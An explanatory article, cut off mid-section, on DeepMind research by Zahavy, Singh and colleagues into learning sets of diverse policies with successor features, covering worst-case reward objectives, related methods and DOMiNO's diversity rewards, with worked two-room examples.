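# Zahavy, Singh and DeepMind colleagues on diverse policies and worst-case rewards

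## Why an agent would learn several policies before it knows its reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers usually fix the reward before training, and training produces one policy suited to it. A policy is a rule that sets the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. From 2021, Tom Zahavy, Satinder Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied agents that must learn before they find out which reward they face. In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) asked which policies such an agent should learn in advance to do well even under the worst-case reward. This is the reward, among all those the agent might face, under which the best policy in its set scores lowest.

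Zahavy wrote the paper with André Barreto, Daniel Mankowitz, Shaobo Hou, Brendan O'Donoghue, Iurii Kemaev and Singh, and they presented it at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Their method builds the set one policy at a time, training each new policy on the reward on which the existing set performs worst. The resulting policies behaved quite differently from one another, although the method has no explicit measure of difference.

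Later in 2021, *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) made difference the goal. It looked for policies as unlike one another as possible, provided each still did its task nearly as well as the best policy. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022), short for Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality, let the designer set how far apart the policies should be. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chess, with a team of players built on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Zahavy and Singh co-wrote all four papers.

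### Features, weights and value

A state is the agent's situation at a given step, such as its square on a grid or the position and speed of a robot's joints. At each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Features are measured quantities that describe the step, such as which item the agent picked up or how fast a joint moved. Reward weights, written w, are numbers that set how much each feature is worth. The reward for a step is the sum of each feature times its weight, called the dot product.

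Suppose a world has two rooms. The first feature is 1 when the agent is in the first room and 0 otherwise, and the second feature does the same for the second room. A policy's successor features, written ψ, list the expected amount of each feature it collects over time. A policy that spends three quarters of its time in the first room over the long run has ψ = (0.75, 0.25). If the weights are w = (1, −1), each step in the first room earns 1 and each step in the second earns −1, so the policy's value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5 per step. If the weights change to (−1, 1), the agent can calculate the policy's new value, −0.5, without taking a step.

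One dot product is enough because the weights stay the same from step to step. The value of a policy is the expected average of φ · w, where φ stands for the features at each step. Since w is constant it comes out of the average:

value = E[average of (φ · w)] = E[average of φ] · w = ψ · w

Because ψ describes how the policy moves through the world and only w depends on the task, an agent that has measured ψ once can evaluate the policy under any reward of this form.

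Zahavy and colleagues used a discounted version in the worst-case paper, ψ = (1 − γ) E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]. The discount factor γ is less than 1 and makes later steps count for less, and the factor (1 − γ) keeps every entry of ψ between 0 and 1 when the features lie in that range. For the follow-up, they switched to the long-run average, as in the two rooms, because they had found that discounting overemphasized the start of each run, which left less diversity over the run as a whole. The value is ψ · w in both versions.

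The idea is older than this work. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) from Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which describes a state by predicting how often the agent will visit every other state. They argued that evaluating old policies on a new task is worthwhile, even though those policies may be mediocre there, because with successor features it takes almost no computation away from training a new one.

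*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example of a commuter's route to the office. The route has length 4 and passes a café whose coffee rates 3 and whose food rates 5. If the commuter has already eaten, and gives distance a weight of −1.5 and coffee a weight of 1, the route's value is −1.5 × 4 + 3 = −3. On a hungry day, food also has a weight of 1, and the value rises to 2. An agent that had stored only the −3 would have to learn the new value from experience.

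### What the agent knows, and when

Zahavy and colleagues assume that tasks differ only in their reward, so actions affect the world in the same way in every task. They also assume that every reward is a linear combination of features the agent already knows, so some choice of weights w reproduces it exactly.

Barreto and colleagues mention two situations that fit this description well: an animal for which food and water change in value as it grows hungry or thirsty, and a factory whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods change. Some simple rewards do not fit it. Suppose the agent in the two-room world earned 1 each time it went through the door. A policy that changes rooms at every step and a policy that stays a hundred steps in each room both have ψ = (0.5, 0.5), yet they would earn very different amounts. No weights on the two room features can express this reward,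 so a guarantee over all w does not cover it.

In principle, one can always fix this by adding features. Barreto and colleagues point out that the reward itself could serve as one, but then someone must know the reward beforehand, and here it is unknown. Years later, Ollivier (2025) noted in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* that it was still unclear what makes a good set of features for tasks outside their linear span, and derived optimal features for three families of such tasks.

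The agent learns its set of policies before it receives w and acts only afterward, so its uncertainty is about a future task. It never has to act on a wrong reward that nobody corrects, and the method would not protect against one. An agent given a mistaken w would choose whichever policy scores best under it.

Choosing a policy is harder when the agent must commit before it knows the reward. Regan and Boutilier (2010) studied this problem in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, considering software that must serve a user without first asking about every preference. They preferred to minimise the greatest possible regret, which is the shortfall in value against the best policy for the true reward. A standard alternative is to pick the single policy with the best worst-case value.

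In the two-room example, suppose that only two rewards are possible, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An agent that must choose a single policy in advance can guarantee at most 0, by dividing its time equally, because spending more time in either room gives a negative total under one of the rewards. An agent with two policies, ψ = (0.75, 0.25) and ψ = (0.25, 0.75), can choose the better one after seeing the reward and get 0.5 in either case. The advantage of a set over a single policy depends on which rewards are possible, and a wider range of rewards can remove it.

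A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent in its environment, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Most research on robust decision processes has dealt with uncertainty about these transition probabilities rather than about rewards. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui observed that the best policy is very sensitive to the probabilities, which people often estimate badly. Uncertain transitions are still the core of the field in Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which treat uncertain rewards among the connections to other models. In the two-room world, a robust decision process would allow for a door that sometimes sticks. Zahavy and colleagues assume that the door's behavior is known and let the rewards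 in the rooms vary. They also look for a set of policies, whereas the solution to a robust decision process is typically a single policy.

### Two ways to use a set of policies

Once the agent knows w, it has to use its set of policies to choose how to act. The simple way, called the set-max policy, is to compute ψ · w for every policy in the set and follow the one with the highest value throughout.

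With generalized policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent chooses again in every state. For each available action, it calculates how much reward each policy in the set would collect if the agent took that action now and followed the policy from then on. It then takes the action with the highest total under any policy. With successor features, this takes little computation too, provided the agent stores them for each state and action, because each total is again one dot product with w.

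The commuter example shows how this can beat every policy in the set. Barreto and colleagues give the agent three known routes: one by café A, one by café B, and a roundabout one that goes through a park and then past both. With weights of −1.5 on distance and 1 each on coffee and food, the best plan is to go straight to café A, then to café B and then to the office, which none of the three routes does. From home, the route by café A rates highest, so the agent sets out on it. At café A it compares the routes again, and now the rest of the park route rates highest, so it switches to that and completes the best path.

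Zahavy and colleagues prove that generalized policy improvement never does worse than set-max, for any reward and any set of policies. If the agent took the top-rated action in its first state and then followed the policy behind that rating, it would collect at least as much as any policy in the set collects from there. At the next state, it departs from that policy only for an action rated at least as highly as the policy's own, so the departure cannot lower the total. The same holds at every later state. The agent therefore does at least as well from each starting state as the best policy in the set for that state, whereas set-max uses one policy for all starting states. If two starting states are equally likely, and one policy earns 1 from the first and 0 from the second while another does the reverse, set-max averages 0.5 and generalized policy improvement earns at least 1 from either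 state.

The proof assumes the ratings are exact. Barreto and colleagues showed that if the ratings are off by up to ε, the agent may do worse than the best policy in the set by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9.

Zahavy and colleagues call a combination of policies a "set improving policy" if it does at least as well as every member of the set under every allowed reward. A combination that picks a policy at random does not qualify, because it will sometimes pick a poor one and its average will then fall below that of the best member. Set-max is the weakest combination that qualifies, because its value always equals that of the best member. This makes it useful in proofs, since any lower bound on its value also holds for generalized policy improvement, and set-max is much easier to analyse.

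Neither rule can make up for a badly chosen set of policies, so it matters which ones the agent learns beforehand. Barreto and colleagues tested an agent on a 10 × 10 grid scattered with coffee and food, after it had learned one policy that seeks coffee and one that seeks food. Told to seek coffee and avoid food, it did reasonably well at once, though it had never trained to avoid anything. An agent that learned this task from scratch scored much lower at first but eventually overtook it. In the commuting example, too, the agent would never go from café A to café B unless it already knew some route that connects them.

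An agent could try to learn a policy for every w. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) describes *behavior foundation models*, which do roughly this. They train a family of policies indexed by the reward weights, so that each policy is optimal for its weights. Researchers have also continued to study small sets of policies. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) still uses linear rewards, successor features and generalized policy improvement over a set.

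### Why the policies should differ

The worst-case paper begins with practical uses. An agent that faces many tasks can keep a policy for each and reuse it when the task recurs. In a hierarchical agent, a higher-level policy learns when to run each of several lower-level policies, which can speed up learning on one task or help with the next. Near-copies of the same policy would add little in either case.

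Zahavy and colleagues also compare a set of policies to a share portfolio, which carries less risk when its holdings are diverse. They explain in the follow-up that if all the policies behave alike, an adversary who picks the reward can hurt all of them at once. For example, two policies that both spend three quarters of their time in the first room are both worth −0.5 when w = (−1, 1). The comparison is loose, since an investor holds all the shares at once and cannot wait to see which of them rises, while the set-max agent picks its policy after seeing the reward. Zahavy and colleagues also show in the follow-up that diversity does not guarantee lower risk.

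In DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues wanted sets of policies that would also cope with changes in the environment or in the agent's body. The worst-case theorems assume that only the reward varies, so they don't cover such changes, and the evidence for this kind of robustness is experimental.

Another motive is creative problem solving, which Zahavy and colleagues define as the search for an original and previously unknown solution. Mathematicians value a second proof of a known theorem, which often leads to new insights. Zahavy and colleagues also point to chess, where human players can find some winning moves that leading engines miss, such as the one in the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match between Peter Leko and Vladimir Kramnik. In the chess paper they trace such blind spots to the limits of any learning system. Chess is too large for AlphaZero to find truly optimal play,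 so it settles on one hopefully near-optimal solution, which depends on its memory, computing power and training experience. That solution may generalise poorly to positions unlike those it trained on, while another that is equally good in ordinary play might have handled them. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* (2023), Zahavy doubted that every question would have only one answer, even with all the data in the world.

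The last motive concerns the people who write rewards. An engineer who wants a robot to walk in a particular way does not know in advance which reward will produce that walk. Usually, the engineer trains a policy on a first attempt at the reward, looks at the result, then adjusts the reward and trains again until the walk looks right. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that each round could instead give the engineer a choice of several walks, all good by the current reward. The engineer may never write down the weights that would justify the choice.

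## Building a set of policies against the worst-case reward

Zahavy and colleagues judge a set of policies by its value under its worst-case reward. They let the weights w be any vector whose length ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most 1. This cap excludes no task, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. For n policies with successor features ψ¹ to ψⁿ, the objective is

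max over sets of n policies [ min over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 ( max over i of ψⁱ · w ) ]

The innermost maximum is the value of the set-max policy, and the minimum is that value under the worst-case reward. The outer maximum is reached by the set of policies for which this worst-case value is highest.

Searching through all possible sets would be hard, so the method adds one policy at a time:

1. Draw random reward weights and train a first policy on them.
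2. Find the worst-case reward for the current set.
3. Train a new policy on that reward.
4. If the new policy earns more under that reward than the set does, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 takes little computation because, for a fixed set of policies, the value of the best one is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w, which standard software can minimize. Step 3 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and takes most of the computation.

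The cap on the length of w also keeps the loop from training on the same reward every time. The features are never negative, so if each weight could take any value between −1 and 1, the worst case would be −1 on every feature regardless of which policies were in the set. Under the cap, a large penalty on one feature leaves less for the others, so the worst-case reward changes as the set grows.

### The loop in the two-room world

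Suppose the random start gives w = (1, 0). The first policy stays in the first room, so ψ = (1, 0). Its worst-case reward is (−1, 0), and the policy earns −1 under it. For any single policy, the worst-case reward points in the opposite direction to ψ, so the policy earns −‖ψ‖.

Training on (−1, 0) gives a policy that stays in the second room, with ψ = (0, 1). It earns 0 under that reward, so it joins the set. Penalizing only one room no longer does any harm, because the agent would choose the other. The worst-case reward is now (−0.707, −0.707), and both policies earn −0.707 under it. The agent is always in one room or the other, so a third policy trained on this reward also earns −0.707, and the loop stops.

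No other set could have done better. If successor features are never negative and always sum to one, a weight of −1/√d on each of the d features gives every policy a value of −1/√d. The worst-case value of any set is therefore at most −1/√d, or about −0.707 for two features. The condition holds when exactly one feature equals 1 at each step, as with the rooms. Without this condition the bound can fail, because an agent that can avoid every feature can guarantee a value of 0.

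Zahavy and colleagues also prove that the worst-case value strictly improves each time the loop adds a policy. Each set of policies has only one worst-case reward. Under that reward, the new policy earns more than the old set did, and under every other reward, the old set already earned more than its minimum, so the new minimum is higher. When the loop stops, no further policy can raise the worst-case value, because the best possible policy for the current worst-case reward earns no more than the set already does. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy each time, and a learning algorithm that doesn't could end the loop early.

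Zahavy and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the agent can save memory by deleting inactive policies without lowering the set's worst-case value. A policy is active if it ties for the highest value under the set's worst-case reward, as both policies do in the two-room run. The agent may do worse on other rewards, though, since a deleted policy could have been the best choice for one of them.

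### Experiments on a grid and with simulated bodies

The first experiments used a 10 × 10 grid in which each square was empty or held an item from one of four classes. That makes five features, exactly one of which is 1 at each step, so the bound is −1/√5, or about −0.447. Zahavy and colleagues trained each policy for 500,000 steps and used another 500,000 to measure its successor features. The set reached the best possible value in three iterations. Its policies visited different items, and one stayed on the empty squares.

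The researchers used ten features to compare the method with two simpler ways of choosing training rewards. One rewarded a single feature at a time, and the other drew rewards at random. Both improved as they added policies, but the worst-case method clearly beat them on worst-case value, which it was built to improve.

They then tested the sets on 500 random rewards, averaging the set-max policy's value across them. The worst-case method also did better here, which they found "a bit surprising", since they had not designed it for average performance. It needed two policies to reach an average value of 0.07, while the baselines needed four. To reach 0.1, it needed four, while the baselines needed seven and nine. The lead at any given number of policies was small, but training a policy takes far more computation than finding a worst-case reward, so the researchers argued that needing fewer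 policies was worth the added complexity.

In an appendix, they also required the weights to sum to zero, which rules out a reward that penalizes everything. The policies then concentrated more on particular items.

The other experiments used six simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah, Fish, Hopper, Pendulum and Walker) from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of movement tasks. The features were the agent's observations of its position and speed, ranging from 3 numbers for Pendulum to 24 for Walker. The agent never received the task's usual reward. Each policy trained for two million steps, and the worst-case value again rose with each iteration. Pendulum learned to balance and to swing down, while Cheetah, Hopper and Walker learned several ways of moving as well as static postures, some of which the researchers labelled "yoga poses".

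The evidence for diversity here is mostly visual. For each body, the researchers chose the run with the most active policies and plotted those policies' successor features, so the plots show the method at its most varied. A policy can also be distinctive, such as one that holds a yoga pose, without being useful for any task a designer would set.

### Why a single policy can be enough

In the follow-up of June 2021, Zahavy and colleagues objected that their own objective does not require diversity, or even a second policy. A single policy's worst-case value is −‖ψ‖, so the safest single policy is the one with the smallest ‖ψ‖. If policies may choose actions at random, this policy does as well in the worst case as any set, including the set of all policies. The result follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem in game theory.

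In the two-room world, the policy that divides its time equally has ψ = (0.5, 0.5) and ‖ψ‖ = 0.707. It guarantees −0.707, the same as the pair. But if the reward is (1, 0), it earns 0.5 and the pair earns 1. The objective doesn't reflect this advantage because it measures performance only under the worst-case reward, which penalizes both rooms equally, so the agent's choice makes no difference.

The pair does have a better guarantee than any single policy if the only possible rewards are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The pair guarantees 1, and a single policy can guarantee at most 0. The minimax theorem does not apply there because it requires every mixture of two allowed rewards to be allowed too. An equal mixture of these two is (0, 0), under which every policy earns 0, so allowing it would remove the pair's advantage.

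Zahavy and colleagues showed that the loop takes the same steps as a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a known optimization method, applied to minimizing ‖ψ‖. At each iteration, the worst-case reward points directly away from the shortest vector one can form by averaging the successor features in the set. In the two-room run, that average is (0.5, 0.5) and the reward is (−0.707, −0.707). In effect, the loop searches for the single safest mixture of policies, and the set contains the policies it adds along the way. The equivalence also means that the loop is fast, since the number of iterations needed to come within ε of the best value grows only with log(1/ε).

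Zahavy and colleagues had come close to this result in the ICLR paper. They noted in the introduction that the best single policy against the worst-case reward is the one with the smallest ‖ψ‖. But in an appendix they denied any "direct connection" between the policies their loop finds and those found by methods for the single-policy problem, arguing that the two maximize essentially different rewards. The later proof shows that the rewards point in the same direction.

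The loop usually finds several policies because it starts from a random one, which is rarely the safest. The follow-up suggests that the single-policy result probably explains why so few policies were active in the earlier experiments. The minimax argument fails if policies must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. Even then, the agent may still need only one policy. In the two-room world, a deterministic policy that changes rooms at every step also has ψ = (0.5, 0.5).

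When Zahavy and colleagues used the worst-case reward to diversify policies for a simulated walker, it produced nothing new after three iterations. They switched to rewarding differences between policies directly.

### Rewards that the worst case leaves out

In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) tested whether the worst-case sets prepare an agent for the full range of tasks. They ran the loop from many different starting rewards on a 10 × 10 grid with red and green items. The runs produced thirteen different sets, each containing one to four policies. On average, these sets did not perform well across all the test tasks, and Alver and Precup concluded that the method is sensitive to its starting reward.

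The single-policy result explains why all thirteen sets contain a policy that picks up nothing. The only features here are picking up a red item and picking up a green one, so an agent that avoids both has ψ = (0, 0) and guarantees 0. No set can guarantee more, so the loop stops once it has found this policy. If the starting reward penalizes both colors, the loop finds it immediately and the set contains only that policy. If the starting reward favors both, the set contains one policy that collects everything and one that collects nothing, so the agent gets no practice at telling the colors apart.

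The test somewhat disadvantaged the worst-case method. Alver and Precup considered rewards that penalize both colors uninteresting and left them out. The policy that picks up nothing is best for those rewards.

Alver and Precup's method trains one policy for each feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. On the grid, one policy collects red and avoids green, and the other does the reverse. They prove that generalized policy improvement over these policies collects the highest possible total reward for every w. For the proof, they assume that actions have predictable effects and that the agent can collect each feature without touching the others, and they ignore how long the agent takes. In tests where actions went wrong with probabilities of 0.125 and 0.25, the two policies still covered the tasks better than the other hand-picked sets tested.

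Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, changed how the next reward is chosen. Their method looks for the reward on which the set falls furthest short of the best achievable value, a shortfall that Regan and Boutilier would call regret. If the set contains only the policy ψ = (0.5, 0.5), that policy earns little under (−0.707, −0.707), but no policy could earn more, so the shortfall is zero. Under (1, 0) it earns 0.5 where another policy would earn 1, so a method that looks for shortfalls would train on that reward next.

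The best achievable value is unknown before the agent has trained, so Alegre and colleagues use an optimistic estimate based on the tasks it has already solved. They also need to check only a limited number of rewards. As w varies, the value of the set-max policy follows straight segments that meet at corners, where the best policy in the set changes, and the largest shortfall always lies at a corner. The method ends with a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every allowed w.

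Zahavy, Singh and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine collects treasure and loses reward for every step it takes. The worst-case method stopped learning once it had solved the task with the lowest achievable value, although ten different policies are each optimal for some weights. The new method needed thirteen iterations to learn all ten, but with generalized policy improvement it could already reproduce all ten from three policies.

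In Four Room, a larger grid with three kinds of object, the worst-case method had the better set of policies for the first five iterations but then settled on a set that was not optimal. In Reacher, a simulated arm with four targets, the worst-case method's policies covered a wider range of outcomes for the first six iterations, though Alegre and colleagues warn that such coverage need not mean high average value. Their own method solved the arm task after five iterations, and the worst-case method never quite matched it. The worst-case method might still be a reasonable choice when there is time to train only a few policies.

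These comparisons measured average performance, which Zahavy and colleagues had never claimed to optimize. They also used a different range of rewards. Alegre and colleagues allow only non-negative weights that sum to one, which excludes any reward that penalizes a feature, unless the feature itself is negative, like the step cost in Deep Sea Treasure. They say this loses no generality because scaling a reward does not change the best policy, but scaling by a positive number cannot make a negative weight positive. Zahavy and colleagues had warned that the variety of their worst-case rewards depends on using the ball of all vectors up to length 1, and might not hold for other ranges.

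### Later methods for unknown linear rewards

A convex coverage set gives the agent an optimal policy for every allowed reward, but the number of policies in it often grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Bazzan, da Silva and Barreto, a co-author of the worst-case paper, show how to reach the same result with a set that is never larger and can be smaller. The agent also learns a higher-level policy that chooses, in each state, which weights to give to generalized policy improvement, and these can differ from the task's own weights. They prove that the combination is optimal for every linear task whose weights are, again, non-negative and sum to one.

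The method can also handle some rewards that no w expresses, such as a reward of 1 each time the agent goes through the door between the two rooms. Under the best policy for that reward, the agent always heads for the room it is not in. A higher-level policy can produce this behavior by switching between the two room-seeking policies, although the agent must first learn from experience when to switch.

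In Minecart, a standard test with three features, the method came close to optimal with two or three base policies. In a robot-arm task with two to eight features, it outperformed the 2022 method by a wider margin as the number of features grew, even though it had to use half its training budget on the higher-level policy.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, apply the question to language models, where the separate rewards might measure helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Users want different balances, and training a model for each would be expensive. Their algorithm lays a grid over the possible weights and trains a model only where it cannot show that an existing one is good enough. It then removes redundant models. For every weighting, one of the remaining models scores close to the best achievable. Like Alegre and colleagues, they therefore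 limit the shortfall rather than the worst value.

They also prove an upper bound on the number of models the collection needs. For d rewards and two tolerances μ and α, the bound is d(2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1). With three rewards, μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, this is nearly 7,000, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a small collection. In experiments, their collections generally came closer to the best achievable scores than collections of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

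All these methods still need someone to supply the features or the separate rewards. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a main limitation of successor features, since a fixed list of features may leave out important aspects of the environment.

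## Finding different policies that all do the task nearly as well as possible

A single policy can satisfy the worst-case objective, so Zahavy and colleagues changed the goal. The agent now has a task with a known extrinsic reward, meaning the reward that comes with the task, and it looks for several different policies that all do the task well. In the June 2021 follow-up, Zahavy and colleagues wrote the problem as

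maximize Diversity(ψ¹, …, ψⁿ), subject to vᵢ ≥ αv* for every policy i

Here vᵢ is the extrinsic value of policy i, v* is the best achievable extrinsic value, and the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, every policy must earn at least 90% of the best value.

Suppose each step in the first room of the two-room world earns 1 and each step in the second earns 0.5. The best policy stays in the first room, so ψ = (1, 0) and v* = 1. A policy that spends a share p of its time in the first room earns p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p. At α = 0.9, a policy must earn at least 0.9, so p must be at least 0.8. The allowed policy that differs most from the best one has ψ = (0.8, 0.2), at a distance of 0.28. At α = 0.7, p can fall to 0.4 and the distance grows to 0.85. At α = 0.5, the agent may spend all its time in the second room.

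The constraint makes sense only if v* is positive, an assumption that *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) makes explicit. If the best policy earned −10, a 90% threshold would be −9, which no policy could reach.

### Adding one policy at a time

The 2021 method, Diverse Successive Policies, builds the set in sequence, as the worst-case method did:

1. Train a first policy on the extrinsic reward alone and use its value as v*.
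2. Compute a diversity reward from the successor features of the policies found so far.
3. Train a new policy to collect as much diversity reward as possible while keeping its extrinsic value at or above αv*.
4. Measure the new policy's successor features, add it to the set and go back to step 2.

Because training is imperfect, the first policy may not be the best, so the method raises v* to match any later policy that earns more.

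Zahavy and colleagues proposed two diversity rewards for step 2. The "average" reward is −φ · ψ̄, where φ is the features at the current step and ψ̄ is the average of the successor features in the set. The "minimum" reward is the lowest value of −φ · ψᵏ across the earlier policies k. If the set contains ψ = (1, 0) and ψ = (0.8, 0.2), the average reward is −0.9 in the first room and −0.1 in the second, while the minimum reward is −1 in the first and −0.2 in the second.

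The two rewards differ more when features such as velocity can be negative. Suppose one policy runs forward and another runs backward equally fast. Their average velocity is zero, so the average reward does not discourage a third policy from copying either of them. The minimum reward still penalizes running in either direction.

Both rewards stay fixed while the new policy trains, so step 3 remains a standard constrained problem. But they can produce duplicate policies. In the example above, both rewards are higher in the second room, so the third policy would spend as much time there as the constraint allows, which gives ψ = (0.8, 0.2) again. Policies can differ in more ways in an environment with more features, but neither reward rules out a duplicate there either.

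### Why discrimination rewards can get stuck

An established alternative is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". It trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to predict from the current state which policy is running. Each policy gets a higher reward in states that make it easy to identify. If z is the policy and s the state, the reward is log p(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z|s) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct policy and p(z) is the probability of choosing that policy to run.

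Zahavy and colleagues proved that the quantity DIAYN maximizes is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of how a policy divides its time among states. Going downhill on such a function always leads to its lowest value, but going uphill can end at a point on the edge that is lower than the maximum.

In the two-room example, suppose one policy spends 60% of its time in the first room, and a second policy is learning to be distinguishable from it. If the two policies are equally likely, the second scores 0 when it also spends 60% of its time in the first room, 0.22 when it always stays there, and 0.36 when it always stays in the second room. If it starts at 70%, small improvements take it to 100% and a score of 0.22. It stops there because it would have to become less distinguishable before it could reach the better solution.

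Zahavy and colleagues cautioned that random updates and different starting points might help in practice, and that all the local optima might be nearly as good as the best one. They recommended treating the result as an observation about DIAYN's optimization problem, to be explored further.

Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, raise the separate objection that such rewards push each policy away from the average of the set, which does not ensure that every pair of policies differs.

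### A walker, a dog and eight ways to stand

Zahavy and colleagues tested the rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite with α = 0.9. In each experiment, they trained eight policies for a million steps each. When the task was to stand, a two-legged walker trained with the minimum reward learned to stand on both legs, on either leg with the free leg forward or back, and with its legs spread. It also learned to stamp. The average reward produced less variety on this task. When the task was to walk, the average reward led to walks with high knees, with one leg lifted, and with the heels kicked up behind. All but one of the walker policies met the 90% threshold.

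A simulated dog trained without a diversity reward always stood on four legs. With the minimum reward, it learned several ways of standing on three legs and still scored well. In simpler environments, the policies often differed only by symmetry, with one moving clockwise and the next counterclockwise.

The discrimination reward produced some variety in the walker, but less than the two new rewards did. Zahavy and colleagues believed that policies trained for the task were already easy to tell apart, and that this left the agent stuck at a local optimum. They did not test that explanation separately.

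They also tried the method without any task reward, using one computed reward as the constraint and another for diversity. With the worst-case reward as the constraint and the average reward for diversity, the walker learned to crawl, kneel backward and do flick-flack jumps. Without an explicit diversity reward, it mostly held static "yoga" postures, as in the earlier paper.

The researchers judged all this variety by eye, from videos and composite images. They defended this by pointing out that the field had no agreed measure of diversity. They also did not repeat the experiments with different random seeds, so the results show that the method can find distinct behaviors but give little idea of how reliably. The follow-up appeared at a workshop of the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning.

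### Training all the policies together

DOMiNO, which Zahavy and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2023, trains the whole set at once and gives diversity a numerical definition. For each policy, it takes the distance ℓ to the nearest other policy, measured between their successor features. The diversity of the set is half the sum of the squared distances:

Diversity = ½ Σᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψ_nearest‖²

The diversity reward comes from the derivative of this expression. For policy i's own term, the derivative with respect to ψᵢ is ψᵢ − ψ_nearest, which points directly away from the nearest policy. Using this vector as reward weights gives

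diversity reward = φ · (ψᵢ − ψ_nearest)

If a policy has ψ = (0.8, 0.2) and its nearest neighbor has ψ = (1, 0), the weights are (−0.2, 0.2). The policy loses 0.2 for each step in the first room and gains 0.2 for each step in the second. The weights change as the policies change, so the agent keeps a running estimate of each policy's successor features.

This reward only pushes policies apart, as far as the constraint allows. To let the designer choose a distance ℓ₀, Zahavy and colleagues added a term modeled on the Van der Waals force, which makes molecules repel each other at close range and attract at longer range. Each policy's contribution becomes ½ℓ² − ⅕ℓ⁵/ℓ₀³. Its derivative gives the earlier reward multiplied by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³.

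When ℓ is half of ℓ₀, the factor is 0.875, so the policy still has a strong incentive to move away. The factor is 0 at ℓ = ℓ₀ and −0.728 at 1.2 times ℓ₀, where the policy earns reward for moving closer. In the two-room world with α = 0.9 and ℓ₀ = 0.2, the second policy would settle into spending about 86% of its time in the first room, although the constraint would allow as little as 80%. *Dual-Force* (2025) later used the Van der Waals reward to learn diverse policies from recorded data while keeping them close to an expert's behavior.

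### When a gradient can serve as a reward

DOMiNO's diversity reward changes during training because it depends on what the policies currently do, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a fixed reward. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, had worked out when such a changing reward can solve a problem. They studied problems in which the agent must minimize a convex function of its occupancy, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action.

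Suppose the goal in the two-room world is to spend exactly 70% of the time in the first room, and f is the squared difference between the actual share of time spent there and 70%. No fixed reward can express this goal. For any fixed reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, and here a deterministic policy can only spend 0%, 50% or 100% of its time in the first room over the long run.

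A changing reward can do this. The agent trains a policy, then uses the negative gradient of f at the average occupancy of its policies so far as the next reward. That reward favors the second room if the average is above 70% and the first room if it is below. Zahavy and colleagues proved that the average of the policies converges to a solution. With suitable algorithms, the error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. For agents built on deep neural networks, they offered the method as a heuristic.

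The proof requires f to be convex and the agent to minimize it. DOMiNO maximizes squared distances, which are convex, so the guarantee does not cover it. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge in the DOMiNO paper that maximizing diversity is not a convex problem. Their objection to DIAYN therefore also applies to their own method. In the example with a policy fixed at 60%, the repulsive reward would also move a second policy from 70% to 100%, even though 0% is farther from 60%. For non-convex goals, the theory still gives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value, but the agent may not reach it.

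The most diverse set by this measure is also not always the most useful. For example, three policies at α = 0.9 could have shares of 100%, 90% and 80% in the first room. Each is 0.14 from its nearest neighbor, so the squared distances add up to 0.06. If the middle policy became a copy of the one at 80%, the two copies would contribute nothing, but the policy at 100% would be 0.28 from its nearest neighbor, and the sum would rise to 0.08. The repulsive reward pushes a middle policy away from whichever neighbor is closer, so it settles halfway between them. That evenly spaced set is only a local optimum, but in this case it is more useful than the set with two copies.

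### Balancing the task against diversity

Each policy has to trade its two rewards against each other. DOMiNO's first policy trains only on the extrinsic reward and provides the estimate of v*. Every other policy trains on

reward = σ(λ) × extrinsic reward + (1 − σ(λ)) × diversity reward

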